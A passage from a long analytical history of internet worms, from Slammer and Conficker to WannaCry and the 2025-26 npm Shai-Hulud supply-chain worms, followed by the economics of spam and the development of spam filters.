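Slammer was released less than six months later, just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, and a smaller version that came with many other products. David Litchfield, a British security researcher, had found the flaw it exploited, and Microsoft had published a patch on July 24, 2002, 185 days before the worm.

Slammer searched at random, as Code Red had, and used none of the clever methods that Staniford and colleagues had described. But Code Red had to open a connection to each address, and it spent most of its time waiting for machines that never replied. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message that needed no reply, so an infected machine sent copies as fast as its internet line could carry them, averaging about 4,000 a second, compared with 11 for Code Red.

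Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses and regard this as a minimum. The worm's author had made a mistake in the random-number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, and some copies never sent anything to the addresses the researchers were watching. The flaw did little to slow the worm, because different copies started at different points and covered the whole internet between them. Nobody has identified the author, who had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit.

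The usual figure for Slammer's growth, a doubling every 8.5 seconds, seems to contain the same error as the 37 minutes for Code Red. The researchers estimated that each copy found seven new victims a minute, or one about every 8.5 seconds, but continuous growth at that rate means a doubling every six seconds. However, a machine that sends 4,000 probes a second and has 75,000 targets to find would infect about 4.2 a minute, which gives a doubling time of ten seconds. The true value probably lies between six and ten seconds. At 8.5 seconds, a single copy would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. In practice, the worm reached its full scanning rate after about three minutes, and its growth then slowed because its own traffic was clogging the network.

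Administrators reacted faster than they ever had. In 1988, Berkeley had needed 13 hours to post its first fix for the Morris worm. Within an hour of Slammer's release, many sites were blocking all traffic to the port it used, which was easy because little else of importance used that port. But Slammer had reached almost every machine it could infect before anyone set up a filter, so the filters relieved the congestion and prevented few infections. If Slammer had spread through the port used for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

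Slammer's speed also meant that a patch did little to protect machines other than the one it was installed on. If half of the worm's targets had been patched, it would have taken about 20 minutes instead of ten to reach the rest, which would still have been too fast for anyone to respond.

Microsoft released a patch for the SQL Server flaw in July 2002, but many users had not installed it when Slammer spread six months later. The patch required them to copy files by hand, and users of MSDE, the smaller version of SQL Server, often did not know it was on their machines. Microsoft itself had unpatched machines, and the worm disrupted its internal network.

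Slammer did its damage through the traffic it generated, since it carried no destructive instructions. One infected machine could fill an organization's internet line and cut off every other computer behind it. Companies that had patched their own machines could still be disrupted by traffic from those that had not. Bank of America customers could not use some cash machines, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost the terminals they used to enter calls. Airlines canceled flights, and much of South Korea lost internet access for hours. In Ohio, the worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which was not operating at the time, and disabled a safety monitoring display for nearly five hours.

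### Blaster, Witty and Sasser

Blaster attacked ordinary Windows computers, which far outnumbered servers. It used a flaw in a service that ran from startup on Windows 2000 and Windows XP, and it often made machines restart repeatedly. Microsoft later estimated that it infected at least 8 million computers. Maryland's motor vehicle agency closed its offices for a day. A week after Blaster, someone released Welchia, a worm that removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more computers to infect also clogged networks, and it disrupted check-in at Air Canada.

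In March 2004, the Witty worm took about 45 minutes to infect every machine it could reach, about 12,000 in all. Moore, Paxson and their colleagues had predicted something like this after Slammer. A worm as fast as Slammer could search the whole internet in under an hour, so it could reach even programs with fewer than about 20,000 users online, which attackers had thought too rare for a random worm to find. Witty exploited a flaw in firewalls and other security products from Internet Security Systems, and it overwrote random parts of its victims' hard disks until the machines failed.

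Sasser spread through another standard Windows service from the end of April 2004. The Finnish bank Sampo closed about 130 branches as a precaution, and British coastguards had to go back to paper maps. Police arrested the worm's author, Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old German student, within about a week, after acquaintances hoping for a reward from Microsoft identified him.

| Worm | Patch or public notice | Worm appeared | Days between |
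|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda (web server flaw) | October 17, 2000 | September 18, 2001 | 336 |
| Code Red, fast version | June 18, 2001 | July 19, 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 |
| Witty | March 18, 2004 | March 19, 2004 | 1 |
| Sasser | April 13, 2004 | April 30, 2004 | 17 |

Six worms are weak evidence for the conclusion, often drawn at the time, that attackers were getting faster and the interval would soon be zero. Slammer, in the middle of the series, took six times as long to appear as Code Red. Still, in the last three cases owners had less than four weeks, and large organizations could easily spend that long testing a patch. For Witty they had about a day and a half, on a Thursday and Friday.

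### What the worms cost

The most often repeated estimate of Code Red's damage is $2.6 billion, from Computer Economics, a research firm that sold such estimates. Moore and colleagues cite it in the first paragraph of their paper, although two of them had written a year earlier that the worm did little damage.

The firm published at least two estimates. It assumed 760,000 infected computers in the first, which appears in Computerworld's *Study*, and about one million in the second, according to StrategyPage. Computerworld's *Battling the Code Red worm* gives the same cost breakdown as StrategyPage. The last row shows each total divided by the number of computers.

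| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computers infected | 760,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Inspection and repair | $1.29 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Lost productivity | $0.72 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $2.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Cost per computer | $2,640 | $2,600 |

The cost of repairs fell by 15 percent, the number of computers rose by a third, and the estimate of lost productivity doubled, yet the cost per computer hardly changed. The firm appears to have multiplied the number of computers by a fixed sum of about $2,600, much as the Air Staff had multiplied tons of bombs by fifty, but it did not publish a method that would confirm this or rule it out.

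The number of machines is doubtful too. CAIDA saw two million infected addresses between August 2 and 16, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes. Internet providers often gave a home computer a new address each time it connected, so one machine could appear many times in the count. At the same cost per computer, the 359,000 machines infected on July 19 would give a total of about $930 million. This is probably too low for the whole summer, since Code Red II and the second outbreak must have reached some machines that the first outbreak missed.

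It is also hard to say what $2,600 represents. Removing Code Red took a restart and a small patch, while removing Code Red II properly meant rebuilding the machine, which could well cost a company several hundred dollars in staff time. The total also includes the cost of inspecting servers that turned out to be clean, and an estimate of lost output while systems were down, though many employees would have done other work for an hour and caught up later.

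The comparisons between worms are no more convincing. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) puts Nimda at $635 million, about a quarter of its figure for Code Red, although Nimda spread in more ways and was much harder to remove. Its most expensive incident is the ILOVEYOU email of 2000, at $8.75 billion. Its total for all malicious programs fell from $17.1 billion in 2000 to $13.2 billion in 2001, the year of Code Red and Nimda. If these figures are at all reliable, email did more harm than the worms that needed no human help.

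*Counting the cost of Slammer* (jbreland, 2003) reports, from a news article, that the London firm mi2g estimated between $950 million and $1.2 billion in lost productivity over Slammer's first five days. That is between $12,700 and $16,000 for each of the 75,000 infected machines. Such a high figure is not absurd, since most of those who suffered from the congestion had no infected machine. But mi2g's list also gives $2.6 billion for Code Red and $8.8 billion for ILOVEYOU, nearly the same as Computer Economics's figures, so the two firms' estimates may not be independent.

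Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) reviewed these estimates for the Congressional Research Service in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*. They found no standard way of measuring the costs and called the method behind the consultants' worldwide totals "basically anecdotal". For 2003, these totals ranged from $13 billion for worms and viruses to $226 billion for all open attacks. Companies that had been attacked had good reasons to keep quiet about it, so nobody had a sound sample.

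Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both warned of fast worms, estimated in 2004 that the worst plausible worm attack would cost between $52 billion and $103 billion, at least 20 times the figure for Code Red. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2004) questioned how much of such a sum would be an extra loss, since some people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year even without a worm.

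## Why large worms became rare after 2004, and when they came back

The catastrophe whose cost Weaver and Paxson estimated in 2004 did not happen. After Sasser that spring, four and a half years passed before another worm infected millions of computers, even though most computers still ran Windows and more were online every year. Microsoft and network operators strengthened several defenses during that time. Criminals also learned that hijacked computers were more useful to them if they kept running.

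### What each defense blocked

A defender can slow a worm by removing the flaw, making it harder to exploit, or keeping the worm's messages from arriving.

Microsoft began by trying to remove flaws from its code. In January 2002, six months after Code Red, Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features, and for about two months that winter some 8,500 Windows engineers stopped their normal work to look for mistakes in their code. Windows Server 2003, released in April 2003, was the first version of Windows to benefit. The reviewers missed the flaw that Blaster used, but Blaster failed to infect that version, apparently because of a new check for overwritten memory. Defenses built into a new version spread only as fast as people replace their software, so the hundreds of millions of computers running older versions did not benefit.

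Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004, was aimed at machines already in use. Its main protection was a firewall, a program that discards messages the computer did not ask for. XP had included one since October 2001, but it was off unless the owner turned it on. Three days after Blaster appeared, Bekker's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported that Microsoft would turn it on by default. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that people had trouble finding security features, or ignored them for fear that something might break. That fear had some basis, since Virus Bulletin's *XP SP2 wreaks havoc with AV* (2004) lists antivirus programs among those that the new firewall disrupted.

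The update also closed a gap at start-up. Smith (2004) told a mailing list of network operators in *Worms versus Bots* that the old firewall started after the networking software, so a worm's message could get in before the firewall was running.

Seltzer (2004), in *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall*, thought that a firewall on by default from the start would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster, Sasser and Slammer. This is persuasive for Blaster and Sasser, which attacked services that ordinary users never meant to offer to strangers. It is doubtful for Slammer because many of its victims were database servers, often running older versions of Windows, and administrators have to open the firewall on a server that other machines use.

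Microsoft distributed more than 100 million copies of Service Pack 2 within a few months. Companies were slower to install it, and in a spring 2005 survey only about a quarter of their XP machines had it. The update probably reached half of all XP machines sometime in 2005, but it took longer to reach half of all Windows machines because it was not available for Windows 98 or Windows 2000.

Automatic updates shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation. Windows could already download patches automatically in 2001, but Windows XP Service Pack 2 prompted every user to turn this on. The service pack also introduced a memory protection that stops the processor from running instructions stored in areas meant for data, where many exploits put their code. This protection needed new processors to work fully, and XP applied it only to parts of Windows. Windows Vista added a second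 protection in 2007, which loads programs at unpredictable places in memory. Most people skipped Vista, so these protections reached a majority of users only around 2011, when Windows 7 overtook XP.

Home routers helped make large worms rarer, although households bought them to share a broadband connection. A router gives all the computers in a household a single public address and drops incoming messages that none of them asked for, because it doesn't know which computer should get them. Routers were common in rich countries by the later 2000s, though there is no good worldwide count.

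Finally, many internet providers began to block the ports that Slammer and Blaster had used. A provider can block them in an afternoon for millions of customers, including those who don't know about patches. But this doesn't stop a worm from spreading inside a company's network, where machines use the same ports to share files.

The effects of these defenses multiply. Suppose half of the vulnerable machines are behind a router, half of the rest have a firewall, and half of what remains have the patch. Only one in eight is open to the worm. A worm like Code Red would take eight times as long to double, hours instead of minutes, and most administrators could respond in that time. In practice, careful owners tend to have all three protections and careless owners none, so the true share of open machines would be higher.

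### What the measurements can tell apart

The best evidence of Service Pack 2's effect comes from the security company Symantec. It tracked about 30,000 hijacked machines a day scanning for new victims in the first half of 2004 and 5,000 a day in the second half, according to CRN's *Symantec*, an article on the company's report for late 2004. Most of the drop came in mid-August, as Microsoft was releasing the update, and it was largest on the two ports that the new firewall blocked or restricted.

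The timing is striking, but the drop was almost too fast for the update alone to explain. The owners of five in six hijacked machines would have had to install the update within about two weeks, while Microsoft was still releasing it in stages, and people with hijacked machines are not usually quick to update. A firewall against incoming messages also would not have stopped an already infected machine from sending them. The update did limit how many unanswered connections a computer could have open at once, which slows any program that searches for targets at random. The operators of one or two large botnets (networks of hijacked machines under one party's control) may also have switched them off or changed their methods that month.

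Other figures in the same article suggest the opposite. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer researchers, had just estimated that botnets might hold a million machines. Symantec itself counted 7,360 new worms and viruses for Windows in the second half of the year, up from 4,496 in the first, so people were still writing malicious programs in large numbers.

A longer record comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which logged every connection attempt from outside. *A Brief History of Scanning* (Allman, Paxson and Terrell, 2007) covers one day in every thirty of these logs from June 1994 to December 2006. Scanning took off in 1998, and in 2001, the year of Code Red and Nimda, it overtook legitimate traffic. The number of scanning machines peaked in early 2004. From the middle of that year, scans made up a falling share of connection attempts, and scanners a falling share of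 the machines making them. Allman and his colleagues could "only speculate" about the reasons, but they suggested that the aggressive worms of 2003 and 2004 had inflated the peak and that scanners had since learned to keep a lower profile.

One sampled day a month is too few to tell whether the decline began before Service Pack 2 or with it. On the last sampled day, in December 2006, more than two thirds of the connection attempts were still scans, but they came from just over 1 percent of the outside machines. In a worm outbreak, thousands of machines each send a few probes. The concentration in 2006 is what one would expect if attackers used a few dedicated scanners and no longer depended on every victim to find the next.

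Infection rates by Windows version suggest that turning the firewall on by default reduced infections only modestly. Microsoft measures the rate as the number of computers cleaned for every thousand runs of its free removal tool. In one set of these figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, XP with Service Pack 2 had 19.3 infections per thousand, Vista with its second service pack 7.5, and Windows 7 3.8. All three have the firewall on by default, so it cannot explain the differences. XP's first and second service packs are a better comparison, because the firewall was on by default only in the second. Silicon Republic reports that the rate for Service Pack 3 was less than half that for Service Pack 2 and less than a third of that for Service Pack 1. If both fractions are close to the stated limits, machines with Service Pack 2 were infected about two thirds as often as those with Service Pack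 1. Some of that reduction must come from the patches included in the update.

The gain was modest because, by the time Microsoft published these figures, most malicious programs no longer needed to make an uninvited connection to a computer. gHacks' *Windows XP Has 10-Times The Infection Rate Of Windows 7* gives Microsoft's breakdown for early 2011. About 45 percent of the malware Microsoft's tool found needed the user to do something, such as opening a file, and 43 percent used AutoRun, a feature that started programs from USB drives and shared folders. Exploits of flaws that already had a patch were part of the remaining 12 percent.

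The comparison by version has another weakness, because people who buy a new version of Windows early tend to know more about computers. Dark Reading's *Windows 7 Malware Infection Rates Soar* reports that the rate for Windows 7 rose in 2012, and Microsoft attributed a similar rise partly to less expert users adopting it. At the end of 2013, XP had the lowest rate of the three versions. According to TechRadar's *Windows 7 and Vista 'more at risk' to viruses than XP*, Microsoft's tool cleaned 3.24 percent of Vista machines, 2.59 percent of Windows 7 machines and 2.42 percent of XP machines, because one deceptive program had spread widely among users of the newer versions. Microsoft said that this did not reflect how secure the systems were, although it had cited the same measure as evidence of security when the newer versions did well.

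Microsoft (2013) offers a better comparison because it measures how often computers encountered malware separately from how often they became infected. In the first half of 2013, computers running XP, Vista, Windows 7 and Windows 8 encountered malware at similar rates, between 12 and 20 percent, but XP machines were infected six times as often as Windows 8 machines. So the difference was not simply due to users of newer versions avoiding malware. Microsoft was trying to persuade people to give up XP at the time, but that does not easily explain the similar encounter rates.

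Zotob, a worm of August 2005, was the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on the new defaults. It appeared about five days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and it disrupted CNN, the New York Times and many other companies. Nearly all of their infected machines ran Windows 2000, which lacked the new defaults. Windows XP had the same flaw, but the worm failed on machines with Service Pack 2 because a remote attacker needed an administrator's account to exploit it.

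### The turn to botnets

Another explanation is that attackers could still have released large worms but no longer wanted to. A worm that crashes computers makes its author notorious but earns no money, as Sven Jaschan had found. If the owner of an infected computer notices nothing, the attacker can use it for months to send spam, steal bank passwords or flood a website, and can also rent it out.

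Data from Microsoft's removal tool support this account. The tool cleaned 5.7 million computers between its release in early 2005 and the spring of 2006, and CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports that 62 percent of them had a program that gave an outsider control. In eWeek's *Microsoft*, a manager at the company says users of XP with Service Pack 2 were catching infections mainly by clicking on attachments and links. Symantec noticed in 2004 that hackers were publishing fewer exploits, and one of its executives thought some were keeping them secret to profit from them.

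The two explanations, default firewalls and a change in attackers' motives, overlap. Many botnets grew by scanning for the same flaws as the worms, only more slowly, so default firewalls hurt them too. Hijackers turned to email, infected web pages and USB drives, which take more effort because they depend on someone making a mistake. If only their motive had changed, they would have kept scanning quietly, so scanning must have become less productive against home computers. The change in motive better explains why attackers who could still build a large worm, most clearly those behind Conficker, did so little damage with it.

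### Conficker

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker used. It released the patch outside its normal monthly schedule because attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes Microsoft's view that this appeared to be the first truly "wormable" flaw in Windows in several years. That supports the idea that the security push and the memory protections had made such flaws rarer, although it is Microsoft's assessment of its own product.

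The worm appeared 29 days later, on November 21. One security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) explain in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that the first version could infect a machine only if it lacked the patch and was not behind a firewall. Enough machines met both conditions for the worm to spread quickly, especially within companies. The second version, released on December 29, also spread through USB drives and weak passwords on shared folders, so it could reach machines that a firewall would have protected.

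Estimates of Conficker's size varied by a factor of ten. Early in 2009, *Conficker statistics* (2009), on the antivirus company ESET's site WeLiveSecurity, gave 1 to 1.5 million as more likely than the popular figure of 9 to 10 million, while another company estimated 15 million. The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers that fought the worm, counted 4.6 million addresses. A member of the group explains in Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* why the true number could be higher or lower. Home computers inflate such counts, as they did for Code Red, but a whole company may appear under one address. A year after the outbreak, the group put the total between 5 and 13 million machines. That was roughly 1 percent of the world's billion or so PCs, a share similar to Blaster's.

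Every day, infected machines used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The Working Group figured out the formula and registered or blocked the addresses first. When the worm's author raised the number to 50,000 a day across more than 100 countries' domains, the group organized a response in under three weeks. The response cut off most of the machines, but small errors let the author update nearly a million machines.

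Machines infected with Conficker briefly displayed fake antivirus software in April 2009. Close to a million people bought it for between $50 and $100, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the ring, which had taken $72 million. This is the only substantial theft that anyone has tied to Conficker. The Rendon Group reports speculation that publicity had frightened the worm's author off, or that he was waiting for a buyer. His control was never complete after early 2009, so his restraint and the Conficker Working Group's defense both deserve some credit for limiting the damage.

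Asghari and colleagues used infected machines' daily requests for instructions to measure how quickly owners removed the worm. In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, and then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014. Working back at the median rate gives a peak of about 5.6 million, which is evidence for the low end of the group's range. Several countries had set up national centers to warn infected customers through their internet providers, but infections did not fall faster there. Countries with more XP and Vista machines had higher peaks. Many owners of unlicensed copies of Windows had turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copies.

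Conficker led Microsoft to change another default. In February 2011, an update stopped XP and Vista from automatically running programs from USB drives. Within months, infections by malware that spread this way fell by more than half on both systems.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The next two outbreaks used the same flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had found it and written an exploit, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier.

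| Outbreak | Patch | Worm appeared | Days between | Machines infected | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | October 23, 2008 | November 21, 2008 | 29 | 5 to 13 million after a year | $72 million to the fake antivirus ring; cleanup unknown |
| WannaCry | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 | 200,000 to 300,000 | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| NotPetya | March 14, 2017 | June 27, 2017 | 105 | Unknown, at least 50,000 | About $10 billion |

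WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded $300 or more to release them. It spread to about 150 countries in a day, until a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that he found in its code. Copies that could reach the address shut down, so the final number of infections depended a good deal on luck. Almost all of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch existed. The British and American governments blamed North Korea. Victims paid only about $140,000 in total.

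In England, the worm disrupted about a third of the organizations that run National Health Service hospitals, which canceled thousands of appointments. The government put the cost to the service at £92 million, about four fifths of it for computer repair work after the attack. Worldwide cost estimates in the billions come from consultants and insurance modelers and are as doubtful as those for Code Red.

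NotPetya began as a poisoned update to an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, but paying could not recover the files. Inside a company it spread through the flaw and with administrators' passwords found on infected machines, so one unpatched computer could bring down hundreds of patched ones. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The $10 billion damage estimate comes from the White House, and nobody has published the method behind it. Some of the companies' own figures are firmer. The shipping firm Maersk reported losses of up to $300 million and reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the delivery company FedEx lost about $400 million. Microsoft first counted fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide, so it must have missed most of Maersk's.

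Home users mostly escaped both outbreaks. Their routers, firewalls and internet providers blocked the port, and automatic updates had installed the patch on many of their machines. The damage fell on organizations whose computers trusted one another and whose administrators had postponed a patch. The defaults of 2004 blocked entry from the internet, but a worm inside a company's network faced much the same conditions as in 2003.

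Equipment without such defaults was no safer than Windows had been. In 2016 the Mirai botnet spread to about 600,000 cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying factory-set passwords.

### Worms in a software registry

Since September 2025, attackers have released worms that spread through npm, the public registry from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript packages. These worms use neither a memory flaw nor an open port. Most programs depend on hundreds of packages, many of them included because other packages require them.

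The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, stole the passwords and keys on a developer's machine when the developer installed an infected package. If one of the keys allowed the developer to publish packages, the worm added itself to those packages and republished them. It infected more than 500 packages in its first days. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) records further waves in November and December 2025, with a new ability to destroy data. In December npm canceled the kind of long-lived publishing key the worm had been stealing.

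In February 2026, researchers found another self-spreading program in 19 packages that imitated popular tools, some of them AI coding assistants. Help Net Security still called it a rare example of its kind in *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). On May 11, a larger wave hit TanStack, a widely used set of packages, and spread from there to packages linked to Mistral AI and UiPath. According to Akamai, the attackers this time hijacked the project's automated release process instead of starting with a stolen key, so the poisoned packages carried genuine certificates of origin. If an owner canceled the stolen credentials, the program deleted the files in the owner's home directory. A day after the attack, copies of the worm's source code were on the public internet.

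In August, one compromised account was enough to infect hundreds of packages, as Underhill (2026) reports in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*, gives 1,000 packages with 2 billion downloads. Twelve days later, Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, gives 444 packages with 2 billion downloads a month. These may have been separate waves, but even so, the download figures are a poor measure of the number of victims. They appear to count the packages' normal traffic, much of it from automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same file, rather than installations of infected copies.

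Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the security company Aikido found a known version of the worm in four new releases in September, after a gap of 111 days. The gap must apply only to that version, since others were spreading in August. Its return is still a bad sign, because the registry's scanners should catch a program researchers have already described more easily than a new one. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, argues that such attacks went from novel to ordinary within the year.

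Nobody has a reliable total for the losses. One of the few definite cases is the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet, which linked the theft of about $8.5 million from its customers to keys exposed in the November 2025 wave. Far fewer developers have been infected than there were victims of Blaster, but one developer's keys can open a whole company's systems.

A firewall does not block an infected package, because the victim's computer requests it, and patches do not help because the attack uses no flaw in Windows. The nearest equivalent to the firewall of 2001 is a setting in some installation tools that refuses any release less than a few days old. Researchers have usually caught an infected release by then. When these settings appeared, users generally had to turn them on themselves.

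### How long the window lasted

If a window of offense dominance ends once a remedy exists, worms hardly had one. Berkeley posted its final fixes 48 hours after the Morris worm, and Microsoft had patched every flaw used by the large Windows worms from Code Red to NotPetya before the worm that used it appeared. A general remedy also came quickly, when Windows XP went on sale with a firewall in October 2001, about three months after Code Red.

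The window lasted much longer if it is measured by when default settings protected people who did nothing. After Code Red, Microsoft took three years to turn the firewall on by default, and it took four or five years for most Windows machines to have it. Counting from the Morris worm, it took at least sixteen years. These figures apply to attacks from the internet on ordinary computers. Inside company networks the window was still open in 2017, and for the software registry it has been open since September 2025.

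## Spam and the filters that contained it, 1994 to 2026

Unlike a worm, spam, or unwanted bulk mail, does not need a flaw in the computers it reaches, because the designers of internet mail intended every mail server to accept messages from strangers. A sender could reach a million people for almost nothing and leave each of them to delete the message. Filters eventually hid most spam from most readers, but nearly half of all email was still spam in 2025.

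### From one advertisement to nine messages in ten

On May 3, 1978, Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation, advertised a new computer to 393 people on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* calls it possibly the first spam and describes it as an attempt to reach every ARPANET address on the West Coast. One recipient claimed it had shut down his system, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd*. The network's administrators reprimanded Thuerk, as CJR's *And that's the way it was* (2013) recounts, but he made some sales.

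A reprimand was enough to stop spam in 1978 because nearly everyone on the network worked for an institution that could discipline them. By 1994 anyone could buy an internet account. That April, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a worldwide system of message boards. Angry replies overwhelmed their internet provider, which closed their account, but they claimed to have earned $100,000 and wrote a book telling others how to do the same. Companies were soon selling lists of millions of email addresses. In 1996 the internet provider AOL won the right in court to block messages from the bulk mailer Cyber Promotions.

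Spam was still a small part of email at the end of the 1990s. Brightmail, a filtering company, put spam's share of email at 8 percent in late 2001 and 40 percent a year later. The later figures in the table come from MessageLabs, which filtered mail for businesses. Digital Trends' *Nearly 9 of 10 Email Messages are Spam* reports the 2006 figure, Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* reports the 2008 and 2009 figures, and the SANS Internet Storm Center reports the 2010 figures. The last column gives the number of spam messages per legitimate one.

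| Period | Spam's share of email | Spam messages per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2001 | 8% | 0.1 |
| Late 2002 | 40% | 0.7 |
| 2004 | 72% | 2.6 |
| 2005 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 2006 | 86.2% | 6.2 |
| 2007 | 84.6% | 5.5 |
| 2008 | 81.2% | 4.3 |
| 2009 | 87.7% | 7.1 |
| 2010 | 89.1% | 8.2 |
| August 2010, the peak | 92.2% | 11.8 |

Spam's share of email rose by only eight points between 2008 and 2010, but mail servers had to handle almost twice as much spam for each message that somebody wanted. Schaffhauser (2009), in *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage*, gives MessageLabs's estimate of 107 billion spam messages a day in 2009. MessageLabs's customers had bought a filter, so they may have received more spam than most email users.

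### What a sender can afford

Bulk mail pays as long as

$$c < r \times m$$

where c is the cost of sending one message, r is the share of messages that lead to a sale, and m is the sender's profit on each sale. A letter that costs 25 cents to print and post, for a product with a $50 profit, must produce a sale from one recipient in 200. At $80 per million messages, roughly what a spammer charged for delivery in 2008, an email needs one buyer in 625,000.

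For years nobody outside the spam business had a reliable value for r. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it by infiltrating Storm, a botnet whose hijacked computers received their instructions through intermediate machines. They ran eight of these intermediaries and altered the instructions passing through them, so that links in the spam led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no money or personal details. They counted each visitor who reached the purchase page as a sale.

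In 26 days Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages under these altered orders. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The links brought 10,522 visits and 28 sales, all but one for male-enhancement products. At an average price of just under $100, the sales would have brought in $2,731.88.

So r was one sale per 12.4 million messages, and revenue was $7.86 per million messages. Online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40 to 50 percent, so the sender earned at most $3.93 per million. A spammer who rented a botnet at $80 per million would have lost 95 cents of every dollar spent. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners were probably advertising on their own behalf, so their main expense was the wages of a few programmers.

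Kanich and colleagues estimate that they intercepted about 1.5 percent of the botnet, which implies that the whole pharmacy campaign earned about $7,000 a day and would have earned some $3.5 million a year if it had never paused. A security specialist at IBM had said that Storm was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". In this case at least, spam earned much less than people who fought it believed. The sample is small enough that chance alone could have put the number of sales anywhere between about 19 and 40, and Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against applying their rate to other campaigns. But even 40 sales would support a price of only $5.60 per million messages.

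A filter lowers r. If f is the share of messages that reach an inbox and s the share of those that lead to a sale, then r = f × s, and the most a sender can afford per message is f × s × m. A filter that cuts f tenfold cuts that maximum tenfold, from $3.93 per million messages to 39 cents. The amount of spam may not fall, because a sender whose costs are still below 39 cents per million can recover his income by sending ten times as many messages. Kanich and colleagues report that filters pushed spammers to send more, which helps explain why spam's share of email rose for years while filters improved.

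### Blocklists, keyword rules and the law

The earliest widely used defense, from 1997, was the blocklist, a published list of addresses that had sent spam. Mail servers that subscribed to one refused any message from those addresses. Spammers responded by sending their mail through other people's computers, and their demand for these computers led to the first large botnets.

Blocklists were quick by 2008. Of the 40,864 Storm machines that reported deliveries, 81 percent appeared on one list, which held 4 to 6 million addresses at a time. Most of these were listed before Kanich and colleagues saw them receive any orders, and the rest were typically added within 90 minutes. But a hijacked computer could send a lot of spam in that time, and the spammers could then use another. Kanich and colleagues estimate that Storm's campaigns to infect new machines could add between 3,500 and 8,500 a day.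 MessageLabs found in 2006 that 63.4 percent of spam came from new or unknown sources. Many mail servers also accepted messages from machines that had been on the list for days.

Rules that looked for suspicious words worked well at first. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found that looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7 percent of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. Graham, a programmer, spent about six months adding such rules. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, they flagged more legitimate mail. He thought most users would find losing a real message about ten times worse than receiving a spam. Spammers could also test their mail against any fixed rule and respell words until the mail passed.

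Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. The act allows companies to send unsolicited advertising if they identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and let recipients opt out. It also overrode stricter state laws, including one in California that would have required recipients' prior consent. Spam made up more than half of all email when the act passed and 72 percent the next year. Prosecutors won some cases against large spammers, but most spam came from people who broke the rules and hid behind hijacked computers, often in another country.

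Graham had suggested a different use for such laws, which was to make spam easier to filter. Companies that wanted to stay legal had to add text explaining why their message was not spam and how to cancel a "subscription", and filters recognized that text easily. He expected laws to reduce the spam people saw, even if they did not reduce the amount sent.

### Filters that learn from mail

A statistical filter learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail which words distinguish them. In 1998, Mehran Sahami and colleagues at Microsoft Research presented one at the same conference where Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented another. Four years later, hardly anyone was using either. Graham suggests in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that poor accuracy was the reason. Pantel and Lin's filter, the better of the two, caught 92 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16 percent of legitimate mail.

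Graham's own version, which he published in August 2002, made the method popular. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and counted how often each word appeared in each set. If a word appears b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones, its spam probability is

$$p = \frac{b/B}{b/B + 2g/G}$$

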